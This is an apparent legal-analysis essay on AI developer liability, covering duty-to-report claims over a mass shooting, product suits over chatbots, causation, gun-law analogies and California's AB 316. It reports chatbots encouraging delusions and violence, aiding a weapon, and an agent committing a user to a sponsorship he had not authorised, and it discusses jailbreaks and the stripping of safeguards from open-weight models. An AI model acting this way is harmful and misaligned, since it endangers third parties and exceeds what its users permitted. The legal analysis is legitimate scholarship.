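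A landlord has less insight into a tenant than a therapist has into a patient, but can remove the tenant. In *Uccello v. Laudenslayer* (1975), a California appeals court held that a landlord who knew that a tenant kept a dangerous dog, and could end the tenancy, owed a duty to a child whom the dog attacked. OpenAI could likewise close an account that it knew to be dangerous, and it did, so the comparison helps the families mainly with the second account. They could argue that a company that bans someone for planning gun violence should take reasonable steps to stop her from signing up again. The comparison gives less support to a claim that OpenAI should have warned others, because a landlord who evicts a violent tenant does not normally have to warn people who live nearby.

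OpenAI's best comparison is to a telephone company, which nobody expects to listen to calls or report them. The comparison has the same weakness as Ball's telephone argument, since ChatGPT composes its own answers. It fits even worse once a company's software has scanned the messages and its staff have read them. OpenAI made a version of this comparison in the fight over the chat logs, citing the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the act does apply, it lets a provider contact the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone faces an emergency involving death or serious injury.

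A chatbot company can remove a user, much as a landlord can evict a tenant, and after a human review it knows some of what a therapist would know about a patient. This is a reasonable basis for a narrow legal duty, though such a duty would extend existing law.

The families face another difficulty if the shooter did not name a target. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighborhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the boy had not threatened an identifiable child. *Thompson* is a serious obstacle if Van Rootselaar wrote about mass shootings in general, but the families' position is much better if she named her school or a classmate. The logs may show whether she did.

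The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a stalking case that would not raise this problem. The plaintiff says she sent OpenAI a detailed notice naming the user as her stalker and explaining how ChatGPT was helping him. OpenAI allegedly called the report "extremely serious and troubling," promised to act and did nothing. It had earlier restored his access and apologized to him for the inconvenience. If she proves this, OpenAI knew who the dangerous person and the intended victim were, as the clinicians in *Tarasoff* did.

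A company can also take on a duty voluntarily. NPR (2026) reports that OpenAI says in a blog post that it notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible" risk to others. But OpenAI published the post after the shooting. A person who starts to help a stranger and does it badly is usually liable only if the effort increased the danger, replaced someone else's duty or led people to rely on it. The Tumbler Ridge families would have trouble proving any of these, because banning the account probably didn't make the shooting more likely and nobody in the town knew about the review.

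### What a duty to report would cost

A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients, while a chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its software flags 90 of them and one in a thousand of the others. That produces about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. If human reviewers then clear 99 percent of the innocent users who were flagged and none of the attackers, the company would report 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people. Armed police might go to the homes of some of those innocent people because of a short story they wrote.

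Real reviewers would do worse. Lior notes that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence, and that violent talk is common online. She also worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to monitor users' medical, legal and personal conversations, and would give governments access to what they find. People who fear being reported, including some whom a chatbot might have persuaded to get help, may stop telling it about violent thoughts.

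Lior nevertheless favors a narrow duty. She argues that confidentiality is weaker online than in therapy, so it is less of an obstacle to imposing a duty. That argument is uncomfortable because it treats users' existing lack of privacy as a reason to give them even less. Her better point is that the Tumbler Ridge duty could apply only after software has flagged a conversation and a person has reviewed it, so the company would have no new reason to read everybody's messages.

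Such a duty would give companies a reason not to employ reviewers, because a company without them never learns anything it must report. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. The complaint in *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, would test that view. A father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in the five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. If no person saw the warnings, the judge will have to decide whether Google should have had someone review them.

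Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. A legislature could copy that rule for credible threats of violence and protect companies that report in good faith. It would also have to choose a threshold for reporting. OpenAI's threshold is imminent harm, while the one in *Tarasoff* is serious danger, so someone collecting weapons for an attack next year may meet the *Tarasoff* standard but not OpenAI's.

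### Suing over the chatbot itself

The rule that there is no duty to rescue protects people who merely fail to help, but not a company whose own conduct creates or increases the danger. A shooting victim can therefore argue that ChatGPT was badly designed without having to show that OpenAI should have called the police. A "failure to warn" claim in product law is also separate from any duty to report a shooter, because it concerns warning users about a product's dangers. So a victim could lose on the duty to report and still win on a defective product.

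California law lets a plaintiff prove a design defect in two ways. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused her injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), bystanders as well as buyers have been able to sue, so a student shot by a ChatGPT user would not need to have an account. She would still have to prove that the design contributed to the shooting and that the shooter's crime did not break the chain of causation, an issue gun makers have litigated for decades.

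Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies to products but not to services. The most important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app and died by suicide. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character Technologies argued that software cannot be a product because it is not a tangible good.

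In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the product claims continue. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. A chatbot's tendency to flatter users is harder to classify, because the developer trained it into the model but users encounter it only as words.

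An older case about a book drew a similar distinction. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) recounts how two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected their suit against the publisher. It held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

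Corley must follow *Winter* but not *Garcia*. OpenAI can argue that advice on an ammunition device is information, like the advice on mushrooms in *Winter*. The families can answer that the publisher in that case sold every reader the same text, while ChatGPT allegedly looked at one person's device and helped her improve it. Jay Edelson, who represents the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, drew a similar contrast with search engines when he told Claims Journal (2026), "This is not someone typing into Google 'Where can I buy a gun?'" The families' argument is strongest for general features, such as safeguards that stop working when a user claims to be writing fiction, because improving those features would not require a court to judge each answer.

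Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters less than it seems from the dispute. If Corley decides that it is a service, the victims can't claim strict liability, but they can still claim that OpenAI designed it carelessly.

Conway's ruling also matters for developers whose models other companies deploy. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the model behind Character.AI and supplied computing services that the app could not run without. Conway held that, if this was true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component that it helped build into the app. She also let Garcia claim that Google aided and abetted the app maker. That claim requires knowledge, which Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its models might show. She stressed that Google had tailored its services to one customer. A developer that sells everyone the same access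 to a model, and knows nothing about a particular app, would have a better defense.

The aiding and abetting claim against OpenAI is harder to win for the same reasons. The reviewers may have known that Van Rootselaar was dangerous in June 2025, but the families must also connect that knowledge to substantial help with the shooting. Failing to call the police does not usually count as help. Advice on a weapon could count, but if ChatGPT gave it through the second account, OpenAI will argue that nobody at the company knew who was asking.

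*Garcia* later settled (TechFreedom, *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, 2026), so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. California's state courts may provide answers instead. In July 2026, lawyers there told a judge that about two dozen suits over ChatGPT could become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). An earlier order had paused challenges to the complaints in several of those suits while the court considered handling them together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

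### The free speech defense

OpenAI argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. Courts have protected entertainment companies after earlier school shootings. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed at a Kentucky high school sued companies behind violent games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old shooter had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. It found the shooting too unforeseeable to create a duty of care and warned that liability for the ideas in such works would raise serious constitutional problems.

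A state can punish someone for encouraging violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. If that test applies to chatbot conversations, most claims based on encouragement would fail, since the developer does not choose the chatbot's words and may not want anyone hurt.

One reply is that a chatbot's output isn't speech, because no person decides what it will say. Conway wrote in *Garcia* that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* by FIRE, a free speech group that calls her analysis cursory. She rejected the defense "at least for now," as Payne put it in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025). She also held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. AEI, a Washington think tank, regards that right as the central constitutional issue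 in the case. A company can rely on it even if a chatbot has no rights of its own.

The users' right makes the "not speech" reply unattractive. If chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. A court can avoid that result by treating the output as speech and asking whether it helped someone commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man* when he murdered three people. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting. Unlike OpenAI, the publisher had conceded, for purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. But ChatGPT tailors its answer to what the user has just told it about her plans, which a publisher cannot do for its readers.

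The First Amendment defense mainly threatens the product claims. It is much weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what employees did after reading the messages, and the families could make it even if every answer from ChatGPT had been harmless. That claim is more vulnerable to the lack of an established duty to report. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) suggests that these cases could lead to a definitive ruling on whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. But Corley could send the cases to British Columbia or dismiss them for lack of a duty without deciding that question.

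### The Soelberg and Adams suits

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their Connecticut home, and then killed himself. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. Both estates say the chatbot confirmed his paranoid beliefs, including that his mother was trying to kill him. They allege that it helped create his motive, whereas the Florida State plaintiffs allege that it helped with the planning of the shooting.

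First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco in December 2025. Later that month Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. Both plaintiffs claim strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, along with wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Lyons says OpenAI rushed or ignored its own safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used.

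These product claims do not depend on a duty to report Soelberg to the police. They are also less vulnerable than the Florida State suits to the argument that the same information was available elsewhere, because a search engine would not have produced months of replies agreeing with him. OpenAI can point to his existing mental illness and argue that he would have become violent anyway, though expert witnesses will probably disagree about that.

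A jury could reduce the damages for Soelberg's estate because of his own fault. Adams did nothing wrong, but even her estate may not collect everything from OpenAI. Under California's Proposition 51, a careless defendant can owe all of the financial loss, but it pays for pain or lost companionship only in proportion to its share of the fault. Suppose a jury in a negligence case awards a victim's family $500,000 for financial losses and $10 million for lost companionship, and puts 80 percent of the fault on the killer and 20 percent on OpenAI. OpenAI would owe the $500,000 plus $2 million, and the family would have to seek the other $8 million from the killer's estate.

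In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the bank's case in state court. It relied on *Colorado River Water Conservation District v. United States* (1976), which lets a federal judge step aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is handling a parallel case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Chief Judge Richard Seeborg faulted OpenAI for treating that doctrine as mandatory.

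Seeborg refused both requests. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one and found that none of the doctrine's factors favored deferring to the state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or whether the conversations caused either death.

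Seeborg's reasons could still matter to other victims of chatbot users. He wrote that a design that encourages delusions and violence toward others is not necessarily the same defect as one that encourages self-harm, and that OpenAI may have known about one risk without knowing about the other. Most of the suits in California's state courts concern suicide or other harm to users. If those plaintiffs prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous to suicidal people, Adams's estate and the families in Tumbler Ridge will still have to prove that it knew, or should have known, about the danger to people other than its users.

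## Gun makers and social platforms: when someone else commits the crime

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless must still show that the carelessness caused an injury somebody else inflicted. Under the "but for" test, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. She must also show proximate cause, a link close enough for the law to impose liability. Gun makers and social media companies have fought for years over these requirements and over separate claims that they aided and abetted criminals who used their products. The gun suits led Congress to shield the industry in 2005, and New York and California have since passed laws that use an exception to the shield.

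### Whether it would have happened anyway

Suppose a terrorist working alone would have a 2 percent chance of carrying out a poisoning, and a carelessly released model raises that chance to 3 percent. If the attack succeeds, his victims must show in a civil case that it would more likely than not have failed without the model.

If 1,000 people made similar attempts, 20 would succeed without the model and 30 with it. The model made the difference in 10 of the 30 successes, so the chance that it did so in this case is one third, and the victims lose. If the model had raised the chance of success to 5 percent, 50 attempts would have succeeded, and the model would have made the difference in 30 of them, or 60 percent, so the victims would win on this point. In general, if *a* is the chance of success without the model and *b* the chance with it, the probability that the model made the difference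 is (*b* − *a*)/*b*, which exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the chance of success.

Courts have used this doubling threshold in suits over drugs. When *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts could not show that the drug doubled the risk.

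The rule deters badly in both of the poisoning examples. At 3 percent, the developer pays for none of the 10 successful attacks it caused, and at 5 percent it pays for all 50 although it caused only 30. Under a proportional rule, victims with $9 million in losses would recover $3 million in the first example and $5.4 million in the second. Some states do something similar for patients. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court let a family sue over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a man's chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent. But courts have mostly confined that approach to medical malpractice, and a California appeals court rejected it even in a malpractice case, *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

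Victims will rarely have such percentages, but they may not need them. A chat log could show that the attacker failed four times at one step and succeeded after the model corrected his method, which is much better evidence than a statistic about attackers in general. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using these logs as the main evidence in cases about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. A log can also help the developer, for example by showing that the attacker already had the answer from a textbook.

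Encouragement is harder to assess than technical help. In 2021, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had taken a crossbow to a royal residence to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot on the Replika app had called his plan "very wise." According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the judge who sentenced him found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. That finding would not have been enough to prove but-for cause in a civil suit, because Chail had other reasons to attack and might have gone ahead without the encouragement.

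### When a crime breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later act that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A deliberate crime often counts as one, but not if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

Two old railroad cases show the difference. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), gasoline leaked from a derailed tank car and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if he had been careless with the match, but not if he had meant to start a fire. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried a young woman past her station, and she had to walk back through an area known to be dangerous, where two men raped her. Virginia's highest court held that the railroad could be liable because the risk of an attack was a main reason not to leave her there.

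The grandmother who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice is in a similar position to the woman in *Hines*. Fraud is the main danger in letting strangers copy a person's voice without consent, so the fraud should not excuse a company that carelessly omitted a consent check. If a burglar used the app to dub a video that he sent to his accomplice, the burglary would have nothing to do with the missing check.

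Many cases will depend on how specifically the developer had to foresee the harm. Yao argues that foreseeability is hard to apply to language models because a developer cannot predict a particular output. Yao discusses Lior's view that failures of this general type are foreseeable even if each instance is not, and accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but thinks it does not settle how to divide the blame between the developer and the user. Lior's view is closer to existing law, since courts usually require the defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm. Juries already divide blame among several defendants, and a chat log would give them more evidence than they usually have.

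A manufacturer's distance from the crime also matters. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care. A gun typically passed through a distributor and a dealer, and often through later buyers or a thief, before it reached the killer. A developer that publishes a model for download can make much the same argument, but a company that runs its own chatbot cannot, because its product answers the criminal directly.

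### Knowing that some customers are criminals

A plaintiff who claims aiding and abetting alleges that the company took part in the crime, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a 2016 federal law that makes a person liable for "knowingly providing substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. Mayer Brown (2023) notes that plaintiffs have also brought such claims against banks, energy companies and drug makers. The relatives alleged that ISIS recruited and raised money on the platforms, and that the companies knew this and did not remove the accounts. The Ninth Circuit let the claim continue, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

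The Court held that a company is liable only if it helped with the wrong itself, here the nightclub attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that helping ISIS generally was not enough. The companies had built platforms for everyone and given ISIS no special treatment. The plaintiffs argued that recommendation algorithms had promoted ISIS's posts, but the Court regarded the algorithms as passive too, according to Paul, Weiss (2023).

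Two years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), again unanimously. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She had little doubt that some of these sales took place and that the manufacturers knew about them. But the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, not to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the criminal dealers or any particular illegal sale. Failing to police dealers was an omission, and omissions rarely count as aiding a crime. Mexico also objected to guns with Spanish-language names that appeal to cartel members, but Kagan wrote that law-abiding Hispanic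 Americans may like those guns too.

Kagan contrasted both cases with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or about 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

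General knowledge of crime is not enough to make a seller an accomplice, because almost every seller of a useful product has it. A phone maker knows that drug dealers buy phones. If that knowledge made it an accomplice, it would have to investigate its customers or leave the market. The drawback of the rule is that a company can keep earning money from a predictable amount of crime, even, the Court said, if it could take steps to reduce it.

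Suppose a developer's abuse team estimates that 2,000 of its 50 million users are running romance scams, in which a criminal courts a victim online and then asks for money. The developer has not aided the scams merely by staying in business. But suppose employees review one man's account and conclude that he is a scammer. If they close the account, the company has not helped with his later crimes. If they leave it open and the model keeps writing his messages to victims, a victim can identify the criminal, the crime and the help the company gave. Mexico could not identify all three in its suit against the gun makers.

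The developer would argue that it treated the man like every other customer. That argument worked for Twitter, but the Court also noted that Twitter had not encouraged or advised ISIS, whereas the model wrote these letters at the man's request. I doubt the argument alone would get the victim's claim dismissed, though the case would be new. If the sales team had also offered the man a discount for sending 10,000 messages a day, the case would look much like *Direct Sales*.

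Neither decision binds a state court applying its own tort law, because both interpret federal statutes. Justice Jackson wrote separately that Mexico's claim failed under the gun statute whether or not the same conduct would count as aiding and abetting elsewhere. A legislature can also set a lower standard for liability, as California did by covering reckless help with sexual deepfakes. A negligence claim does not require that the developer knew of a particular criminal, so victims of a careless developer will usually have a better chance with negligence if they can establish a duty of care.

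### The federal shield for gun makers

Gun victims usually cannot sue manufacturers or sellers for negligence. In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in response to a wave of suits over criminals' use of guns, as *Supreme Court Blocks Mexico’s Gun Lawsuit* (2025) recounts. The law bars most civil suits against manufacturers and sellers over harm from criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It allows some claims over defective designs, but if the gun went off because of a deliberate criminal act, the law treats the crime as the sole proximate cause of the harm, so judges and juries do not get to decide whether it was a superseding cause.

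The exception that matters most for AI allows suits against a company that knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the suit depends on an underlying, or predicate, violation. Mexico tried to use it with its aiding and abetting claim.

Courts have disagreed about which statutes count. In 2000, New York City sued gun makers over the supply of guns to criminals under the state's general public nuisance law. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held in 2008 that this law did not qualify. It limited the exception to statutes that expressly regulate guns, that courts have applied to gun sales, or that clearly concern such sales.

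Relatives of nine victims of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut succeeded with another general statute. The gunman had killed 20 children and six adults with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. The relatives sued Remington, the company behind the Bushmaster brand. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected their main argument, that selling such a rifle to civilians was itself wrongful. But it ruled 4–3 that they could pursue a claim that Remington had violated the state's unfair trade practices law by promoting the rifle for illegal, combat-style attacks. The majority held that this law applied to gun marketing even though it did not mention guns.

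Remington later went bankrupt, and in February 2022 its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. The settlement shows how much a narrow exception can be worth, but it is weak evidence that the families would have won at trial. They would still have had to prove that the advertising influenced a young man who did not buy the rifle himself.

The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes that the 2025 decision did not settle when a statute is "applicable" to gun sales. In a concurring opinion, Justice Thomas suggested that plaintiffs may also need an earlier ruling that the company broke the law. That requirement would have stopped a suit like *Soto*, because no court had already found that Remington violated the Connecticut statute.

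### "Reasonable controls" in New York and California

New York responded to the Second Circuit's 2008 decision by passing a law that expressly regulates guns. California followed in 2022 with a law that uses the federal exception, as the Governor of California's *New California Law Holds Gun Makers Liable* (2022) openly states.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 2021 | July 2023 |
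| Main duty | Use reasonable controls to keep guns from being sold, possessed or used unlawfully in the state | Use reasonable controls, and take reasonable precautions not to supply dealers or distributors that lack them |
| Also forbids | Knowingly or recklessly contributing to a danger to the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct | Selling or marketing "abnormally dangerous" products that create an unreasonable risk in California |
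| Who can sue | Attorney general, city lawyers, people harmed by a violation | Attorney general, city and county lawyers, people harmed in California |
| Main ruling | Appeals court rejected a challenge to the whole law | Trial judge would not hear a challenge to the controls rule and found the "abnormally dangerous" rule probably invalid |

The controls are mostly ordinary business practices. New York's examples include screening buyers and tracking inventory to prevent theft and sales to "straw purchasers," who buy guns for people who cannot legally own them. California Civil Code section 3273.51 also requires a manufacturer to be attentive to the companies it supplies. This addresses the weakness in Mexico's case, because a manufacturer can break the California rule without taking part in a dealer's crime. A plaintiff would still have to prove a knowing violation and proximate cause, as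 federal law requires.

The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, challenged New York's law before anyone had enforced it against its members. The Second Circuit held in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025) that the law fits the federal exception because it expressly regulates guns. The court also rejected the argument that "reasonable" is too vague, since many statutes use that standard and New York's lists examples. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 15, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Justices Won’t Hear Gun Industry Challenge to NY Liability Law* (2026) reports. Officials and private plaintiffs can therefore keep using the law, though the Court's refusal does not mean it approved the decision.

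The victory is narrow because an industry that challenges a whole law before it is enforced must show that the law has no valid application, and the judges needed only one example to reject that claim. They imagined a manufacturer that knowingly skips background checks and unlawfully sells a gun to a man who then shoots someone. New York's law also covers recklessness, while the federal exception requires a knowing violation. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result but called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run" the federal shield, and he expected many individual suits to fail. National Shooting Sports Foundation (2026) complained to the Supreme Court that a state can now escape the shield by copying a general tort duty into a statute about guns. That describes New York's strategy fairly, but Congress worded the exception in a way that leaves room for it.

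A federal trial judge in California held in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Bonta* (FindLaw) that the same association could not yet challenge the controls rule, because its lawyers could not explain how its members planned to violate it. The judge was less favorable to the rule on "abnormally dangerous" products, and thought it could punish a Tennessee company for shipping a lawful rifle to Arizona if someone might foreseeably carry it into California. States generally cannot regulate sales made entirely in other states. A state AI law that penalized a developer for releasing a model in Texas, because it might reach California, would face the same objection.

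A "reasonable controls" law would be a useful template for AI laws. It creates a duty to strangers and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Without such a law, the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting have to argue from older cases that such a duty exists. For a developer that runs its own model, reasonable controls might include checking who is asking for dangerous biological details, closing flagged accounts and preventing banned users from signing up again. An AI version of California's supply rule could bar developers from selling access to deployers that have no safeguards.

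The pattern suits such a developer better than it suits a gun maker, which has no contact with a rifle's owner after the sale. It suits the developer less well in other respects. A gun maker can comply without restricting what anyone says, but a duty to limit a chatbot's answers raises First Amendment questions. There is also less agreement about good practice in AI, so juries would have more room to invent standards, which is Ball's objection to negligence suits. A legislature could reduce that problem by listing examples, as New York did.

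Such a law would not by itself solve the problem of but-for cause, but the legislature could also create a rebuttable presumption of causation when a company knowingly omitted a listed control.

### Jailbreaks, altered models and several models

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Developers have a poor argument that a jailbreak is a superseding cause, because users have tried to jailbreak every major chatbot and another attempt is hardly unforeseeable. The dispute should be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. A developer is easier to blame if it ignored a trick posted on a public forum three months earlier than if the attacker invented a new method after 400 failures.

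But-for cause may give the developer a better defense. If a reasonable fix would only have delayed a determined attacker by an hour, the injury would probably have happened anyway. The developer may also argue that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. If the rival was careless too, a court should hesitate to accept this argument, because each company could then avoid liability by pointing to the other's model.

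Open-weight models raise a harder problem because anyone can download and alter them. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain that people who modify a model can increase its risks by improving its abilities or removing its safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse to give advice on chemical weapons, someone else may be able to override that training. Williams and colleagues doubt that the original developer can predict or prevent every dangerous modification. They list clarifying tort law as one option for policymakers but warn that it may not be enough.

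Product cases about removed safety guards give some guidance. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand after the factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial alteration that destroyed a safety feature. By that reasoning, a developer would not be liable for harm done with a model after a stranger removed its safeguards. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which concerned a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, the same court allowed a claim because the manufacturer might have purposely designed the forklift for use without the guard. A victim could argue that publishing a model's weights for others to retrain makes its safeguards detachable too.

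New York's court later held, in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), that a manufacturer may have to warn people of the danger of removing a guard. A warning helps a worker at a meat grinder, but it does nothing for the victim of a criminal who deliberately removed a model's safeguards. California's rule is more favorable to victims because the manufacturer must show that the alteration was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and people now routinely remove models' safeguards. The plaintiff would still have to show that releasing the model was careless or that its design was defective. She could also sue whoever published the altered version. That person knows much better than the original developer what it is for, but may be anonymous.

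Sometimes a criminal uses several models. If one model supplied a recipe and another explained how to get the ingredients, and he needed both, each is a but-for cause of the crime. But if each model gave him everything he needed, neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have been enough. Courts still treat each as a cause in that situation. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railroad merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property, and the court held that the other fire did not relieve the railroad of liability.

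Victims have the hardest time when only one of several models helped the criminal and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and one shot hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. That rule depends on both hunters having been careless. If a criminal tried three chatbots and two had good safeguards, a court should not make the developers of those two prove that their models did not help. A developer that keeps logs can often clear itself, but a model running on the criminal's own computer may leave no log that anyone else can find.

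In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, without proving which company made the pills. Each maker's payment depended on its share of the market. That was reasonable because the companies all sold the same drug, but it would work badly for AI. Suppose that 80 percent of would-be attackers use model A, which answers 1 percent of their dangerous requests, and 20 percent use model B, which answers 40 percent. If damages were divided by market share, A's developer would pay 80 percent. But if 1,000 attackers made one request each, A would answer 8 and B would answer 80, so dividing damages by the number of dangerous answers would make B's developer pay about 91 percent. A court that extended *Sindell* to AI should divide damages by dangerous answers, though the parties would need reliable tests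 of how often each model refuses.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

When an AI agent causes harm, a defendant might also argue that the AI acted autonomously. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars this defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system (California Civil Code section 1714.46). The law therefore covers deployers, users and people who alter open-weight models, as well as developers. According to Baker Botts, some developers have already tried this defense.

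Yao recounts a case, reported by the New York Times, in which a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If he sued the agent's developer in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the deal on its own. It could still argue that he had told the agent to negotiate and had set no spending limit.

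Under AB 316, the plaintiff must still prove carelessness or a defect, and the section expressly lets the defendant present evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also lets the defendant blame others, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Developers may therefore revive part of the old excuse by arguing that they could not have foreseen what the agent would do. Judges will have to distinguish this argument from the forbidden one that no human chose the action. A sensible test would be whether the company offers evidence about the precautions it took and the risks it knew of, or only points to the lack of a human decision.

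*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a response to chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The law should help most in such cases, where the company might otherwise blame the chatbot. It helps much less when a user deliberately attacks a stranger, because the developer can still blame the user.

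## Illinois's biometric privacy law: the most tested private right in privacy law

Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, a company that scans a face or a fingerprint without permission commits the violation itself. The plaintiff therefore doesn't have to connect the company's carelessness to a crime somebody else committed, as a victim of third-party misuse does. People have filed more than 1,500 suits under the law since 2018, according to the National Law Review. The results help show what happens when a legislature offers fixed sums to people who cannot prove a loss.

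Illinois passed the law in 2008, after Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and left its customers unsure who would get their prints. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the geometry of a hand or face, but not ordinary photographs. A private company that handles such data must:

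- publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it destroys them
- tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release first
- not sell the data or otherwise profit from them
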